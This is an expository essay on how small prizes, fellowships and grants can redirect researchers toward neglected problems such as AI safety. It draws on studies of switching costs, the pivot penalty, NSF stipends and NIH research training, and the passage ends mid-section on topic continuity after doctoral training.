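# Small prizes and fellowships as tools for steering research agendas

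## What small awards are and what it means to steer research

Research funders use small prizes, fellowships and grants to draw people toward problems the funders consider neglected. A small award is anything from a few thousand dollars up to the cost of one person's doctorate, as opposed to a grant that funds a laboratory or research centre. The US National Science Foundation provides $159,000 to support a graduate student for three years (NSF, 2026). Most doctorates take longer than that, so the upper limit is somewhere in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

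Steering, or redirection, means getting a researcher to work on a problem they would otherwise have taken up later or not at all. Funders mostly try it on students, postdocs and recent entrants without a permanent post or a laboratory of their own, because changing topic requires these early-career researchers to give up less skill, reputation, equipment and time. A second-year student may give up a year of reading, which is much less than a professor with twenty years of results and a room full of instruments would give up. If a modest sum can change anyone's topic, it is probably the student's. But students also change topics for other reasons, so one who takes the money might have moved anyway.

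### AI safety and its funders

Much of the recent experience with small awards comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Its best-known branch is alignment research. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The field is young. Max Harms, who now manages a small fund in it, recalls in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) that it barely existed when he arrived in 2009. It is also still small. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests on a rough estimate that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. University posts in the subject seem to be few, so a student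 who wants to work on it cannot count on the usual path from doctorate to postdoc to professorship, and often needs an outside stipend in place of a department salary.

Funding for AI safety comes from a handful of donors. The 2025 figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $566 million, with some double counting, and $409 million of that came from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient's grants averaged about $1.8 million, so most of the money in AI safety is not given as small awards. Small awards matter in the field because they reach many people. A donor of Coefficient's size presumably does not want to read a thousand requests for $3,000, so intermediaries do it instead. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants to individuals, and in September 2026 it transferred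 its own career-grant programme to BlueDot.

### Five tools

Economists divide research funding into push funding, which subsidises inputs such as a researcher's time, and pull funding, which rewards outputs. Williams uses this distinction in *Innovation inducement prizes* to compare prizes with patents and grants. It is just as useful for small awards, because the timing of the payment largely determines who bears the loss when the research fails.

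An inducement prize is money or honour that a sponsor promises in advance for solving a stated problem. Windham's *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* gives the example of the Wolfskehl Prize. Paul Wolfskehl, a German industrialist, left money in his will for whoever proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles collected about $50,000 in 1997, 89 years after the prize began. In a goal-oriented contest like this one, the sponsor sets a target and pays only when someone meets it, so the contestants carry the risk. In a best-entry contest, the judges give the award to the year's strongest submission however far it falls short, so the sponsor takes back some of the risk. The Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation by computer combined both forms, offering $2,000 every year for the best program entered and $100,000 for the first one that nobody could tell from a person.

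Williams, citing the economist Paula Stephan, notes that because prize money comes only at the end, academics may be able to compete only when other funds already support the work. A doctoral student, for example, cannot pay this month's rent with a prize she might win in two years. The sponsor also has to know what to ask for, and Williams finds wide agreement that prizes suit basic research badly because nobody can specify the discovery beforehand.

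A recognition prize rewards work that already exists. The Fields Medal in mathematics goes every four years to two to four people under 40, and each winner receives 15,000 Canadian dollars, about $10,600, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians* (2026). The funder takes almost no risk, since the judges can read the theorem before they pay. But the money cannot change work that is already done, so the prize can steer research only through other people who want to win it. Windham reports that many sponsors hope to attract young people this way. These sponsors compete with many others, as Windham cites Harriet Zuckerman's estimate that North America had about 3,000 science prizes in 1992, five times as many as twenty years before.

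With a fellowship, the funder supports a person for a period, often with mentoring, before any result exists. For three years, NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship pays the fellow a stipend of $37,000 a year and the university $16,000 a year toward the cost of education. The fellow owes nothing back if the research comes to nothing, so the funder bears the financial risk and the fellow risks only time. NSF says the fellowship gives fellows the freedom to pursue their own ideas, which is nearly the opposite of steering, but it also says the coming competition will emphasise the administration's priority areas. Fellowships in AI safety are often far shorter. At MATS, for example, newcomers work under a mentor for some months.

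A small grant pays in advance for a project or a stretch of time, so the funder bears the risk. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* go up to $20,000. The application takes around 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about five days and pays in a single lump sum. It has awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 of these grants, an average of about $3,200 each, so it can afford a good many failures.

A targeted call invites applications for funding that is restricted to a stated topic. UK AISI's Alignment Project is a large example. Applicants had to address one of two questions set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Awards typically ran from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, so only the lower end counts as small. The project received more than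 800 applications and funded 60. The funder risks paying for research that fails, while applicants risk writing a proposal on an unfamiliar subject and getting nothing for it, as more than 700 did here. Unsuccessful applicants cannot rely on a second chance soon, because AISI has closed the call and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

A targeted call sets the research topic, while the other four tools set the terms of payment, so funders can combine them. Harms's fund does this for research on corrigibility, roughly the disposition of an AI system to keep its human overseers in charge and let them correct it. Harms expected typical grants of $5,000 to $35,000, paid in advance, and set aside more than $100,000 for retroactive prizes for work done in 2026. Because he announced the prizes during that year, researchers could start projects in the hope of winning one, which made these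 recognition prizes partly inducements. He relies on prizes partly because judges can see the quality of finished work more clearly, and because a prize can get many people thinking about a problem when only a few of them will be paid.

### One student, five histories

Suppose a second-year doctoral student, Ines, is writing a thesis about compressing image-recognition networks so that they run on phones. A foundation that wants more research on human oversight of AI systems offers her $30,000 for a year. When the year ends, the foundation has a signed award letter, a positive final report and a paper with "oversight" in the title, but at least five different sequences of events could have produced those documents.

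Ines may not have planned to work on oversight. Without the money, she would have finished her thesis on compression and taken a job at a phone company. In that case, the foundation redirected her, and if she stays, it gets a career of work on its problem after paying for one year.

Suppose instead that she had been reading about oversight for months and planned to take it up after her doctorate, two years later. The award let her start right away. Speeding her up still counts as steering, but the foundation gained two years of her work rather than thirty. Those two years could matter a lot if the problem is urgent, but they matter little if it will look much the same in a decade.

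In another version she already works on oversight. Her supervisor's grant has run out, a company has offered her three times her stipend to improve its advertising models, and she is about to accept. The award keeps her from leaving. Her topic never changes, so anyone counting changes of topic would miss the effect, but the field has one more researcher than it would have had without it.

In another version of the case, she has no job offer, and her department pays her a secure stipend. She already works on oversight, would have continued without the award, and applied because a friend sent her the link. The foundation has selected someone who was already committed to the work. The award may make her a little more comfortable and help a later employer notice her, but she would have written the paper anyway. Cases like this also make the best publicity, because people who are already committed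 tend to finish what they start.

The last possibility is relabelling, which means describing existing work in a funder's terms without changing it. Ines carries on compressing image networks, running only the experiments she would have run anyway. She adds a paragraph to her proposal on how smaller networks are easier for humans to inspect, and gives her paper a new title. She need not be dishonest, since smaller networks may be easier to inspect.

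Programmes rarely aim at only one of these. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* describes a scheme that took applications from people already in careers aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, people hoping to switch into them, and people just starting out. One budget could therefore pay for retention, redirection and selection, and you could not distinguish them by counting the grantees who now work in the field.

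BlueDot comes closer to asking the right question in its *Career Transition Grants*, the programme that took over those applicants. The grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot has made 84 of them, totalling $5.3 million. It asks applicants whether the funding would change the timing, focus, ambition or quality of their move into the field, or the likelihood that they move at all. A change in timing is speeding up, while a change in focus or likelihood could be redirection, or retention if the person was about to give up. A change in ambition or quality means the same person does the same work better, which is worth funding but isn't steering.

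BlueDot also wants "evidence that you are already moving". Recent action is a reasonable sign that an applicant will follow through, but also that they would have entered the field without the award. A funder who insists on it will therefore tend to turn away the people whose direction the money could change most. BlueDot softens the rule by accepting strong work from other fields as evidence. But its Rapid Grants also favor people who have taken its courses or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity communities.

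Harms aims at redirection more openly. He encouraged applicants to ask for whatever sum would "actually change their research trajectory" toward corrigibility. He reports in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* that over 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million and eight received $132,000 between them. These figures show real demand, but not how many applicants would have worked on corrigibility without the fund. Relabelling is easy here too. Harms ran the first round over email, but Manifund reports that the second moved to a shared platform, where applicants flag their proposals to the fund by including the word "corrigibility". Harms did try to prevent one version of the problem by telling people not to describe their work in gloomier language than they believed.

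### Counterfactuals, selection effects and displacement

The five histories differ in their counterfactual, which is what the same people and the same field would have done without the award. Williams calls estimating it the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes, and it is no easier for fellowships. Nobody can observe what Ines would have done that year if the foundation had turned her down. The foundation can ask her, but she may not know, and she has some reason to please the people who paid her.

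Comparing winners with everyone else does not solve this problem because of selection effects, which are differences in outcomes that come from who was chosen rather than what the award did. In 2026, NSF offered fellowships to 2,500 of nearly 14,000 applicants, choosing them partly for their potential to contribute to science (NSF, 2026). Suppose that in ten years the fellows have published twice as much as the other applicants. Some of that gap would exist even if NSF had named the fellows but given them no money. Similarly, if a panel picks the applicants most interested in a problem, the winners will later work on that problem more than the losers do, whether or not the award influenced them.

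A near-miss comparison tracks what happens to applicants who just won an award and those who just missed it, on the theory that a tiny difference in reviewers' scores reveals little about the applicants themselves. The comparison is less clean when the unsuccessful applicants also receive something. NSF gives some of them an honourable mention, which it describes as a significant national achievement, so comparing them with the fellows would measure the effect of the fellowship relative to a lesser honour rather than no award. To study steering, the evaluator also has to record what both groups work on, because a count of their papers wouldn't show their research topics.

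Even if we knew exactly how the award changed Ines's career, we would not know how much it changed the field. Suppose it redirected her and she took a job on an oversight team. If the team had a second candidate just as good, hiring her did not add a researcher to that team. This is called displacement, when a funded person takes a post that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. How much displacement reduces the award's effect on the field depends on what the other candidate did next. If he found another job in oversight, the field still gained a person, but if he went to the phone company in her place, the field swapped one researcher for another. If the team had been searching for a year without finding anyone it wanted, she displaced nobody.

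## Estimating what it costs to change a researcher's topic

### The switching inequality

Before an award can affect a field, it has to change somebody's decision, and the sum this takes depends on what the person gives up by moving. A researcher will switch topics when

A + V₁ > V₀ + C

Here A is the award, V₁ is what she expects the new topic to be worth to her without the award, V₀ is what the old topic is worth to her, and C is the switching cost, meaning the skill, reputation, equipment and time she loses by moving. A topic's worth includes the grants and jobs it may bring and how much she enjoys the work. Researchers don't make this calculation themselves, and putting a dollar value on enjoyment is a bit artificial, but the arithmetic helps identify whom a small award could persuade to switch.

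In a hypothetical case, a foundation offers two researchers $30,000 each to change topics. One is a laboratory head who has spent fifteen years on one family of viruses, and the other is a first-year doctoral student who has spent two months reading. The figures below are invented.

| | Laboratory head | First-year student |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the old topic (V₀) | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Switching cost (C) | $500,000 | $10,000 |
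| Value of the new topic (V₁) | $1,600,000 | $90,000 |
| Award needed to tip the decision | $900,000 | $20,000 |

To change topic, the laboratory head would have to buy an instrument, accept a slow year from her team and face reviewers who have never heard of her. The foundation's $30,000 would cover about 3% of what she needs. The student would have to read different papers for a term, so the same amount would cover his change of topic and leave $10,000.

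His answer could easily change, though. If he valued the new topic at $115,000, he would switch without any award. If nobody is hiring in the new field and he values it at only $60,000, he needs $50,000 and turns down the award. The award changes his decision only when the shortfall without it, V₀ + C − V₁, is between zero and A, which here is $30,000. A funder can reach people with larger shortfalls by paying more, or reduce the shortfall by lowering the cost of moving (with training, say) or making the new topic more promising (with a job at the end).

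V₀ also includes the grants a researcher could win by keeping her current topic. This matters a good deal for laboratory heads, because a targeted grant of ordinary size gives them little reason to switch if they can get a similar grant for the work they already do.

### What moves NIH grant applicants

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates switching costs from the behaviour of biomedical scientists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose almost anything in its open competitions. It also issues targeted calls, called "requests for applications", and sets money aside for each. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. The calls therefore resemble what a funder of a neglected problem would do, but on a much larger scale.

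If scientists could change topics at no cost, they would apply to whichever competition paid better until the expected payoffs were equal. If the calls openly keep paying better, something must be keeping applicants away, and the premium gives an idea of how much it costs to move. Myers (2024) reports this pattern in a set of lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*. Applications to the calls were further from the scientists' earlier work than open applications were, but they were more likely to win and won larger awards. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* puts first-year awards under the calls roughly 8% above open awards in the same research area and year, and about 22% above open awards to the same scientist.

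The premium alone is ambiguous, since scientists may dislike targeted calls for reasons unrelated to how far the call is from their past work. Myers therefore also modelled each scientist's decision to apply. To measure this distance, he used an algorithm that PubMed uses to find related articles. It gives two documents a high score when both often use the same rare topics. Other things equal, a shared topic that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score. Two virologists probably do similar work if they both write about the same obscure monkey virus, but not necessarily if they both write about cells.

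The model itself is a linear equation:

probability of applying = a + σS + φM + δn

S is the similarity between the scientist's papers and the call, M is the money set aside, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The Greek letters are the weights Myers estimated, and a stands for everything else, including fixed traits of each scientist. His data covered about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls. The average probability of applying was about one in 1,800, as one would expect when some 140,000 scientists could in principle answer every call.

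The equation needs a term for expected rivals because scientists know that larger purses attract more applicants. Without it, an analyst would see scientists passing up large purses and conclude that they care little about money, when some had stayed away to avoid the competition. Nobody records how many rivals a scientist expected, so Myers estimated the number by predicting each scientist's probability of applying from the money offered and the scientist's similarity to the call, adding up the predictions for everyone else, and putting the total into the equation. The method assumes that one scientist's similarity to a call affects another's decision only by making the first a more likely rival.

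This correction raises the estimated effect of money by about 70% in one of the appendix's specifications. Even so, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raises the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity is roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Most people who answer a call, then, were already working on closely related topics.

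The weights σ and φ determine how much money it takes to move a researcher to a less similar topic. A loss of similarity lowers the chance of applying by σ times the loss, and extra money raises it by φ times the extra. Each 1% increase in expected money, M, therefore offsets a fall of φM/σS per cent in similarity, S. Myers calls this ratio the elasticity of science and estimates it at about 0.1, so 10% more expected money offsets about 1% less similarity. Expected money is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a funder can raise it by accepting a larger share of applicants or by making larger awards.

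One per cent of similarity is hard to picture, so Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An unusually close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A more typical one, a standard deviation less similar, would be a trial of a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would want about four times the expected funding to take on the second project, though an outsider might have trouble telling the two apart.

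An early draft put the cost of that step, one standard deviation, at "a four-fold increase in funds, an extra $1 million per year", according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published paper's abstract refers only to "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", but its appendix keeps the fourfold estimate. The average grant in the appendix paid about $400,000 in its first year, including overheads, so quadrupling it adds $1.2 million, close to the draft's figure. The $1 million therefore reflects the cost of American biomedical research. For funders in fields where research costs less, the fourfold estimate is the more useful figure, if either is.

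Redirection can be worth the cost even when it is expensive. In the draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. In the published version he was more favourable, concluding that the scientists who apply to the calls are more productive and that this may more than repay the additional cost. A larger reservation is that his model explains who applies. Some applicants may only be relabelling their work, so getting researchers to change what they study may cost more than getting them to apply.

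### Whether the change lasts

Accounts of Myers's work disagree about whether researchers stay with the new topic after the award ends. Dinerstein (2019), summarising the draft in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, reported that many went back to their main interests. He quoted Myers as thinking that long-run change would probably require "much larger, sustained levels of investments". But in the 2024 slides, Myers answers "yes" to the question of whether redirections persist, and adds that the calls caused significant changes in the winners' trajectories.

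The later answer is more reliable because Myers gave it after revising and publishing the paper, and because the published appendix tracks the topics of winners' papers each year for five years after the funding decision. Dinerstein describes the typical award as a four-year grant of $2 million to $3 million, and papers often come out a year or more after the experiments, so most of what a winner published in those five years would have come from the grant. Myers's "yes" therefore supports the claim that winners did not return to their old subjects during the grant or shortly after it. It doesn't establish whether they were still working on the new topic ten years later, which matters to a funder who wants to redirect whole careers.

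### The pivot penalty

Some of the switching cost comes only after the move, when fewer people use the researcher's new work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured this across most of science. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with the journals its authors had cited over the previous three years. The resulting measure, pivot size, is zero when the two sets of references have the same mix of journals and one when they share no journals. They counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year, so the average hit rate is 5%.

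In 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, the hit rate was 7.4% for the smallest moves from a researcher's earlier work and 2.2% for the largest. A scientist who switches fields, with research divided into 22 broad fields, can expect her chance of a hit to fall by about 40%. Large moves are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues tracked 1.07 million preprints and found that nearly all of those with the smallest moves were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

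These figures could come from selection, since researchers whose work is going badly may be the ones who change topics. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers by the same researcher, which removes any fixed difference in talent, and the penalty remained. But a researcher can still go through a bad period, so they also looked for people who had to move through no fault of their own. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who were building on it have reason to change topics. Hill and colleagues took about 18,500 researchers who had cited a later-retracted paper at least twice, left out anyone who had written the retracted papers, and compared them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After the retractions, the affected researchers made larger pivots and produced fewer hits.

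This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the effect is that of being pushed out of a topic. Unlike a retraction, an award offers scientists something without reducing the value of what they already know. COVID-19 is closer to an award because it drew people toward a new problem. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that the team compared 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million others from 2020. The COVID-19 papers had more impact on average, but their impact was still lower the further the scientists had moved from their previous work.

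The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, praised the data and the breadth of the result. But the reviewer thought that the work neglected the benefits of pivoting, that the timing of rewards or changing preferences at journals might explain some of the pattern, and that fields might be a better basis than journals for measuring a move. Hill and colleagues have a fair answer to the last concern. When they used 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals, pivots looked smaller, as they must with broader categories, but the penalty remained.

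Their answer on timing is less complete. They counted citations over two, five and ten years and found a similar penalty each time, so delayed recognition alone does not explain it. But pivot size compares each paper with the author's last three years of work. If a scientist moves into a new area and stays, her fourth paper there no longer counts as much of a pivot, and any success it has is counted under small pivots. The penalty therefore mostly reflects how papers do when a scientist first enters an area. Dashun Wang, one of the paper's senior authors, told Physics World that changing direction is difficult and carries a penalty "at least initially", which seems the right qualification. It also suggests that a funder who judges a redirected researcher on her first paper will usually be disappointed.

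Citations are also an imperfect measure of work on a neglected problem, because few other researchers are working on the problem and could cite it. A paper might do exactly what the funder hoped and still not be among the 5% most cited in a large field. But if a hiring committee counts citations, the low count still hurts the researcher, so for her the penalty is part of C.

Journal-based measurement also works less well in parts of computer science, which matters for AI safety. Larger pivots go with lower impact in 93.5% of the 153 fields large enough to test, but the largest exceptions are three small computing fields. Computer scientists publish heavily in conference proceedings, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a new journal, so researchers can appear to change topic when they have only published at the same conference again. The larger computing fields follow the usual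 pattern.

### Freedom as part of the price

Researchers also care about choosing their own questions, and Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) estimated how much pay they give up for this freedom. Some companies let their researchers pursue and publish their own science, and others do not. Comparing salaries across people would be misleading because the most able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom, so Stern compared the job offers each biologist received. Offers with more scientific freedom tended to come with lower pay.

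Myers sets out the reasoning in his slides, using Stern's model. A scientist of ability γ earns γ in a job without science and γ + γ(φβ − α) in a job with it, where β is what the science earns the firm, φ is the scientist's share of those gains, and α is her taste for science. (This φ is unrelated to the one in the model of NIH calls.) The scientific job pays less when her taste for science outweighs her share of the gains. The comparison assumes that the firms were equally serious about each offer and agreed on how good the candidate was. It also covers only people with more than one offer, who may not be typical.

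Stern's biologists were choosing between employers, and none of them had to take up a particular topic. Still, if researchers will give up salary for freedom, a funder who restricts that freedom should expect to pay for it. An award can be small if it lets a researcher work on a question she already wanted to pursue, because she values that opportunity and it costs the funder nothing.

Scientists' own statements make them sound far more willing to change topics than Myers's estimates do. Fast Grants, a programme that began funding urgent COVID-19 research in 2020, asked its recipients whether they would change their research if they could spend their existing money without restrictions. Most said they would change it substantially. At first glance, this conflicts with the estimate that scientists want four times the money to switch from one monkey virus to another.

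The results differ partly because survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would change topics. A scientist can imagine a new research programme without buying an instrument or telling a postdoc that her project is over. Fast Grants recipients were also unusual because they had applied for money to work on an emergency, and many had presumably just changed direction to do so. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers would move, or for how much money. Decisions in which people had something to lose are better evidence, so Myers's estimates should carry more weight.

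But the Fast Grants survey also asked about a different kind of move, to topics scientists chose themselves, whereas Myers observed scientists deciding whether to move to topics NIH wanted studied. V₁ in the inequality is much higher for a topic of one's own choosing. Existing grants may also keep scientists on their current topics. Hill and colleagues found that the share of papers acknowledging a grant falls steadily as pivot size grows, and that COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge one at every pivot size. They find this natural, since grants support specific agendas. So a funder may be able to redirect some research cheaply by finding scientists who already want to work on its problem but can't use their current funding to do so. It would have to check that they couldn't have done the work anyway.

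### From established scientists to students

Nearly all of these estimates come from people with a track record. In Myers's sample for studying grant productivity, the average applicant had won a first major NIH grant about eight years earlier and had about 17 papers as first or last author. Hill and colleagues included only researchers with at least five publications and measured career age from the first one. They found the penalty among both younger and older researchers, but even the younger ones had already published several papers. A first-year doctoral student with no papers cannot appear in their data, because she has no earlier references to pivot from.

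The dollar figures and the fourfold multiple therefore do not apply to student fellowships. A student has no laboratory grant to quadruple, and there is no basis for multiplying a $37,000 stipend by four. The general pattern probably still holds. Applicants will mostly come from nearby topics, and choosing a topic that students can reach from what they already know will do more to change this than offering a somewhat larger stipend. A machine-learning student can move into human oversight of AI systems with a few months' reading, while a student of medieval law would need longer.

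Students probably have lower switching costs, if only because they own no instruments, which in biomedicine often cost more than $100,000 apiece. The effects of early training also tend to last, so moving students may be worth more. But there is little evidence that younger researchers move more readily. New investigators made up about 20% of the applicants to NIH's calls in Myers's sample, compared with 26% of those in the open competitions. In 82% of fields, the researchers who wrote about COVID-19 were on average further into their careers than those who did not. Both comparisons are imperfect. For example, senior researchers write more papers and so have more chances to write one on COVID-19. Young researchers may also be willing to move but lack the money or standing to do it quickly, in which case a small award could help.

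Students also have less say over their topics than the inequality implies. A doctoral student in a laboratory usually works with the supervisor's equipment, and often on the supervisor's grant. If the laboratory can't support the new topic, the student also bears some of the supervisor's switching cost, which $30,000 will not cover. The funder may then have to persuade the supervisor too, or offer the student a mentor from elsewhere.

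## Choosing whom to fund: career stage and background

Funders who want to steer research often favour young researchers, on the theory that a student is easy to move to a new topic and then stays on it for a whole career. But Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty among younger researchers too, so youth alone doesn't make moving easy. Better evidence on how much money it takes to move students comes from a graduate fellowship whose stipend has risen and fallen in value over fifty years. The best evidence on whether such moves last comes from young doctors who took research posts at NIH, many of them to avoid serving in the Vietnam War.

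### What a larger stipend buys

NSF started its Graduate Research Fellowship in 1952. It has raised the stipend in occasional jumps, between which inflation has reduced its real value. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, used these changes to estimate how students respond to the stipend's value. They divided the stipend by the average earnings of college graduates aged 21 to 25, to account for the salary a student gives up by going to graduate school. They then compared this ratio with the number of applicants in nine fields from 1969 to 2004, controlling for each field's number of new graduates and its own trend.

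A 10% larger stipend brought 8% to 10% more applications. NSF raised the stipend from $15,000 to $30,000 between 1999 and the 2005 fiscal year, and applications rose from 4,852 in 1998 to 8,939 in 2004. The number of strong applicants also grew. A 10% larger stipend brought roughly 12% more people who scored at least 770 out of 800 on the quantitative part of the GRE, the usual admissions test for American graduate schools, but only about 4% more with nearly perfect college grades.

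But applications can rise without anyone changing career, because students who were going to graduate school anyway have every reason to apply for a larger stipend. Freeman and colleagues therefore also looked at how many US citizens and permanent residents started full-time graduate study in science and engineering. A 10% larger stipend was associated with about 4% more of these students, less than half the response in applications.

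Even that 4% probably overstates the fellowship's effect. Roughly 50,000 such students started each year, so 4% is about 2,000 people, but NSF was giving only about 1,000 fellowships. Other funders may have raised their stipends to match, or students who applied and lost may have enrolled anyway, but the economy may also explain part of the gap. Enrolment grew fastest in 2002, by 13%, just after the dot-com crash. The enrolment estimate doesn't account for unemployment, although the same paper found that one more percentage point of unemployment among college graduates raised fellowship applications by about 10%. The paper uses only 18 years of enrolment data and calls the enrolment result suggestive.

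None of this measures whether anyone changed topic. NSF gave each field awards roughly in proportion to its applicants, so the distribution of awards reflected students' interests. The physical sciences' share of awards fell from 49% in the mid-1950s to 15% in 2004, largely because the mix of applicants had changed. A larger stipend can attract more people to science, or at least more applicants to the funder, without leading any of them to work on a neglected problem.

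The study is more useful to a funder deciding between a few large awards and many smaller ones. With another $10 million in 2004, NSF could have raised stipends by about a third or given 333 more fellowships on top of its 1,020. Those 333 people would have scored only about 5 points lower than the existing fellows on the quantitative test, though 29 points lower on the verbal one. The best rejected applicants looked much like the weakest winners. A funder with a strong applicant pool and a stipend people can live on should therefore usually give more awards. If good candidates are taking better-paid jobs instead, raising the stipend makes more sense, and it attracts people who would otherwise have done something else.

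### Research training during the Vietnam War

From 1953, NIH's Associate Training Program brought recent medical graduates to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research under its scientists for two or three years. The posts counted as military service, which made them very attractive during the Vietnam War to doctors, who otherwise faced the draft. Perhaps a fifth of eligible graduates applied in 1963, and by anecdotal accounts nearly four-fifths did in 1971. Anthony Fauci, who later ran NIH's infectious-disease institute, recalled that he went because he "didn't have any choice".

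The military draft drew in doctors with no particular interest in research, which small awards usually can't do. An ordinary fellowship mostly attracts people who want to do what it pays for. These doctors, however, were going to lose two years to military service in any case, so they gave up very little by spending them in a laboratory. In terms of the switching inequality, the government had cut the value of the alternative.

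*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) compares 1,929 men who entered the programme with 1,146 who reached the interview but did not get in. All of them applied between 1965 and 1975. Historians had thought the records of the unsuccessful candidates were lost until Barbara Harkins, an NIH archivist, found boxes of their index cards in 2015. The economists traced nearly everyone's career up to 2017.

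The trainees had stronger records than the unsuccessful candidates before they applied. According to an earlier draft, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), trainees averaged one prior publication, against 0.6 for the others, and 38% belonged to an honour society, against 26%. To correct for this, the economists estimated each man's probability of selection, e, from his publications, medical school, hospital and other details on record. They weighted each trainee by 1/e and each unsuccessful candidate by 1/(1 − e). An unsuccessful candidate with a 75% chance of selection therefore counted four times, because he resembled the typical trainee, while one with a 20% chance counted 1.25 times.

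After training, 69% of the trainees took a research job, compared with 46% of the others. The weighting reduced this gap from 23 percentage points to 17. The claim in the paper's abstract that trainees were "twice as likely" to choose research refers to odds, not probability. Twice the 46% probability would be 92%.

The gap hardly narrowed over careers of nearly forty years. In their final jobs, 52% of trainees and 30% of the others were in research. The share in research had fallen by about a quarter among trainees and a third among the others. After weighting, trainees also published about 68% more papers over their careers. This effect was at least as large among the roughly 60% of applicants who had published nothing beforehand. A funder looking for people to redirect will often be choosing among applicants like these.

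The interviewers may still have noticed promise that the index cards did not record. Azoulay and colleagues doubt it because, in studies, unstructured interviews add little to the information in a CV. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got in partly because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. The economists had hoped to use the draft lottery as a natural experiment, but a man's lottery number did not predict whether he attended, probably because most had already obtained educational deferments. Any skill the interviewers had at picking future scientists would inflate the 17-point estimate, so it is probably a little high, but they would have needed a lot of skill to account for all of it.

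Trainees also kept something of NIH's style of research. About 20% of their later papers were basic science, compared with 10% for the unsuccessful candidates who went on to publish. Azoulay and colleagues emphasise a "translational" style, which connects laboratory work with the care of patients. Trainees did publish more translational papers, but they published more of almost everything. In the 2019 draft, the increase in translational papers as a share of each man's output was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while the shift toward laboratory methods was clearer. Because the comparison is with unsuccessful candidates and not with the trainees' own mentors, it supports the claim that trainees kept NIH's general approach, but it does not test whether they kept working on their mentors' topics.

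It is encouraging for funders that a few years early in a career can have effects that last for decades. But nearly all the applicants were about 26, so the study cannot show that older doctors would have been affected less. The program was also intensive, with two or three years of full-time work, evening courses and an unusual concentration of talented colleagues, so a three-month stipend may do much less. Men who stayed for three years published 106% more than the comparison group, and those who stayed for two published 49% more, although mentors presumably kept the most promising men for the third year. According to the 2019 draft, attempts to copy the model elsewhere "have not been particularly successful".

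### How doctoral students come to their topics

Many students choose a subject because they like it. Nature Portfolio (2025) asked 568 doctoral students in the United States for their main reasons for enrolling. Continuing in research came first, at 76%, followed by personal interest in the subject, at 61%, and an academic career, at 45%. A funder promoting a problem with few university posts would therefore need to explain the career prospects to nearly half of them. But a subject is much broader than a research topic, so someone may enrol because she loves machine learning and have no strong view on whether to spend four years on compression or on human oversight.

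Around one in three Russian doctoral students start without clear goals, according to research by Nikita Smirnov and Elena Tarasova described in HSE Institute of Education's *Choosing (or Not) a Career in Science*. These students may not be easy to steer, because a student without clear goals can still have a topic from her supervisor.

Funders may also have little time to influence a student's choice of topic. HSE's *Do Thesis Topics Matter* (2026), a survey of 1,539 doctoral students at 161 Russian universities, describes students there as settling on a topic early, finding it hard to change later and getting little support from anyone but the supervisor. A fellowship awarded in the third year would come too late for most of them. Funders have more time where students rotate through laboratories before choosing one.

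Money also shapes the topics of whole fields. The University of Manchester's *Funding for PhDs* matches studentships from the UK's main public research funder with the theses of people who graduated between 2019 and 2023. It argues that the way the country allocates funding can favour some areas over others. This is plausible, since a department with six funded places in one area will probably admit six students to work in it. But matching awards to theses doesn't show what those students would have studied otherwise, and some would have found the same topic at another university.

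After the degree, part of the topic usually survives. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), a study of bioscientists, measures this as

topic continuity = (training topics that reappear after graduation) ÷ (all training topics)

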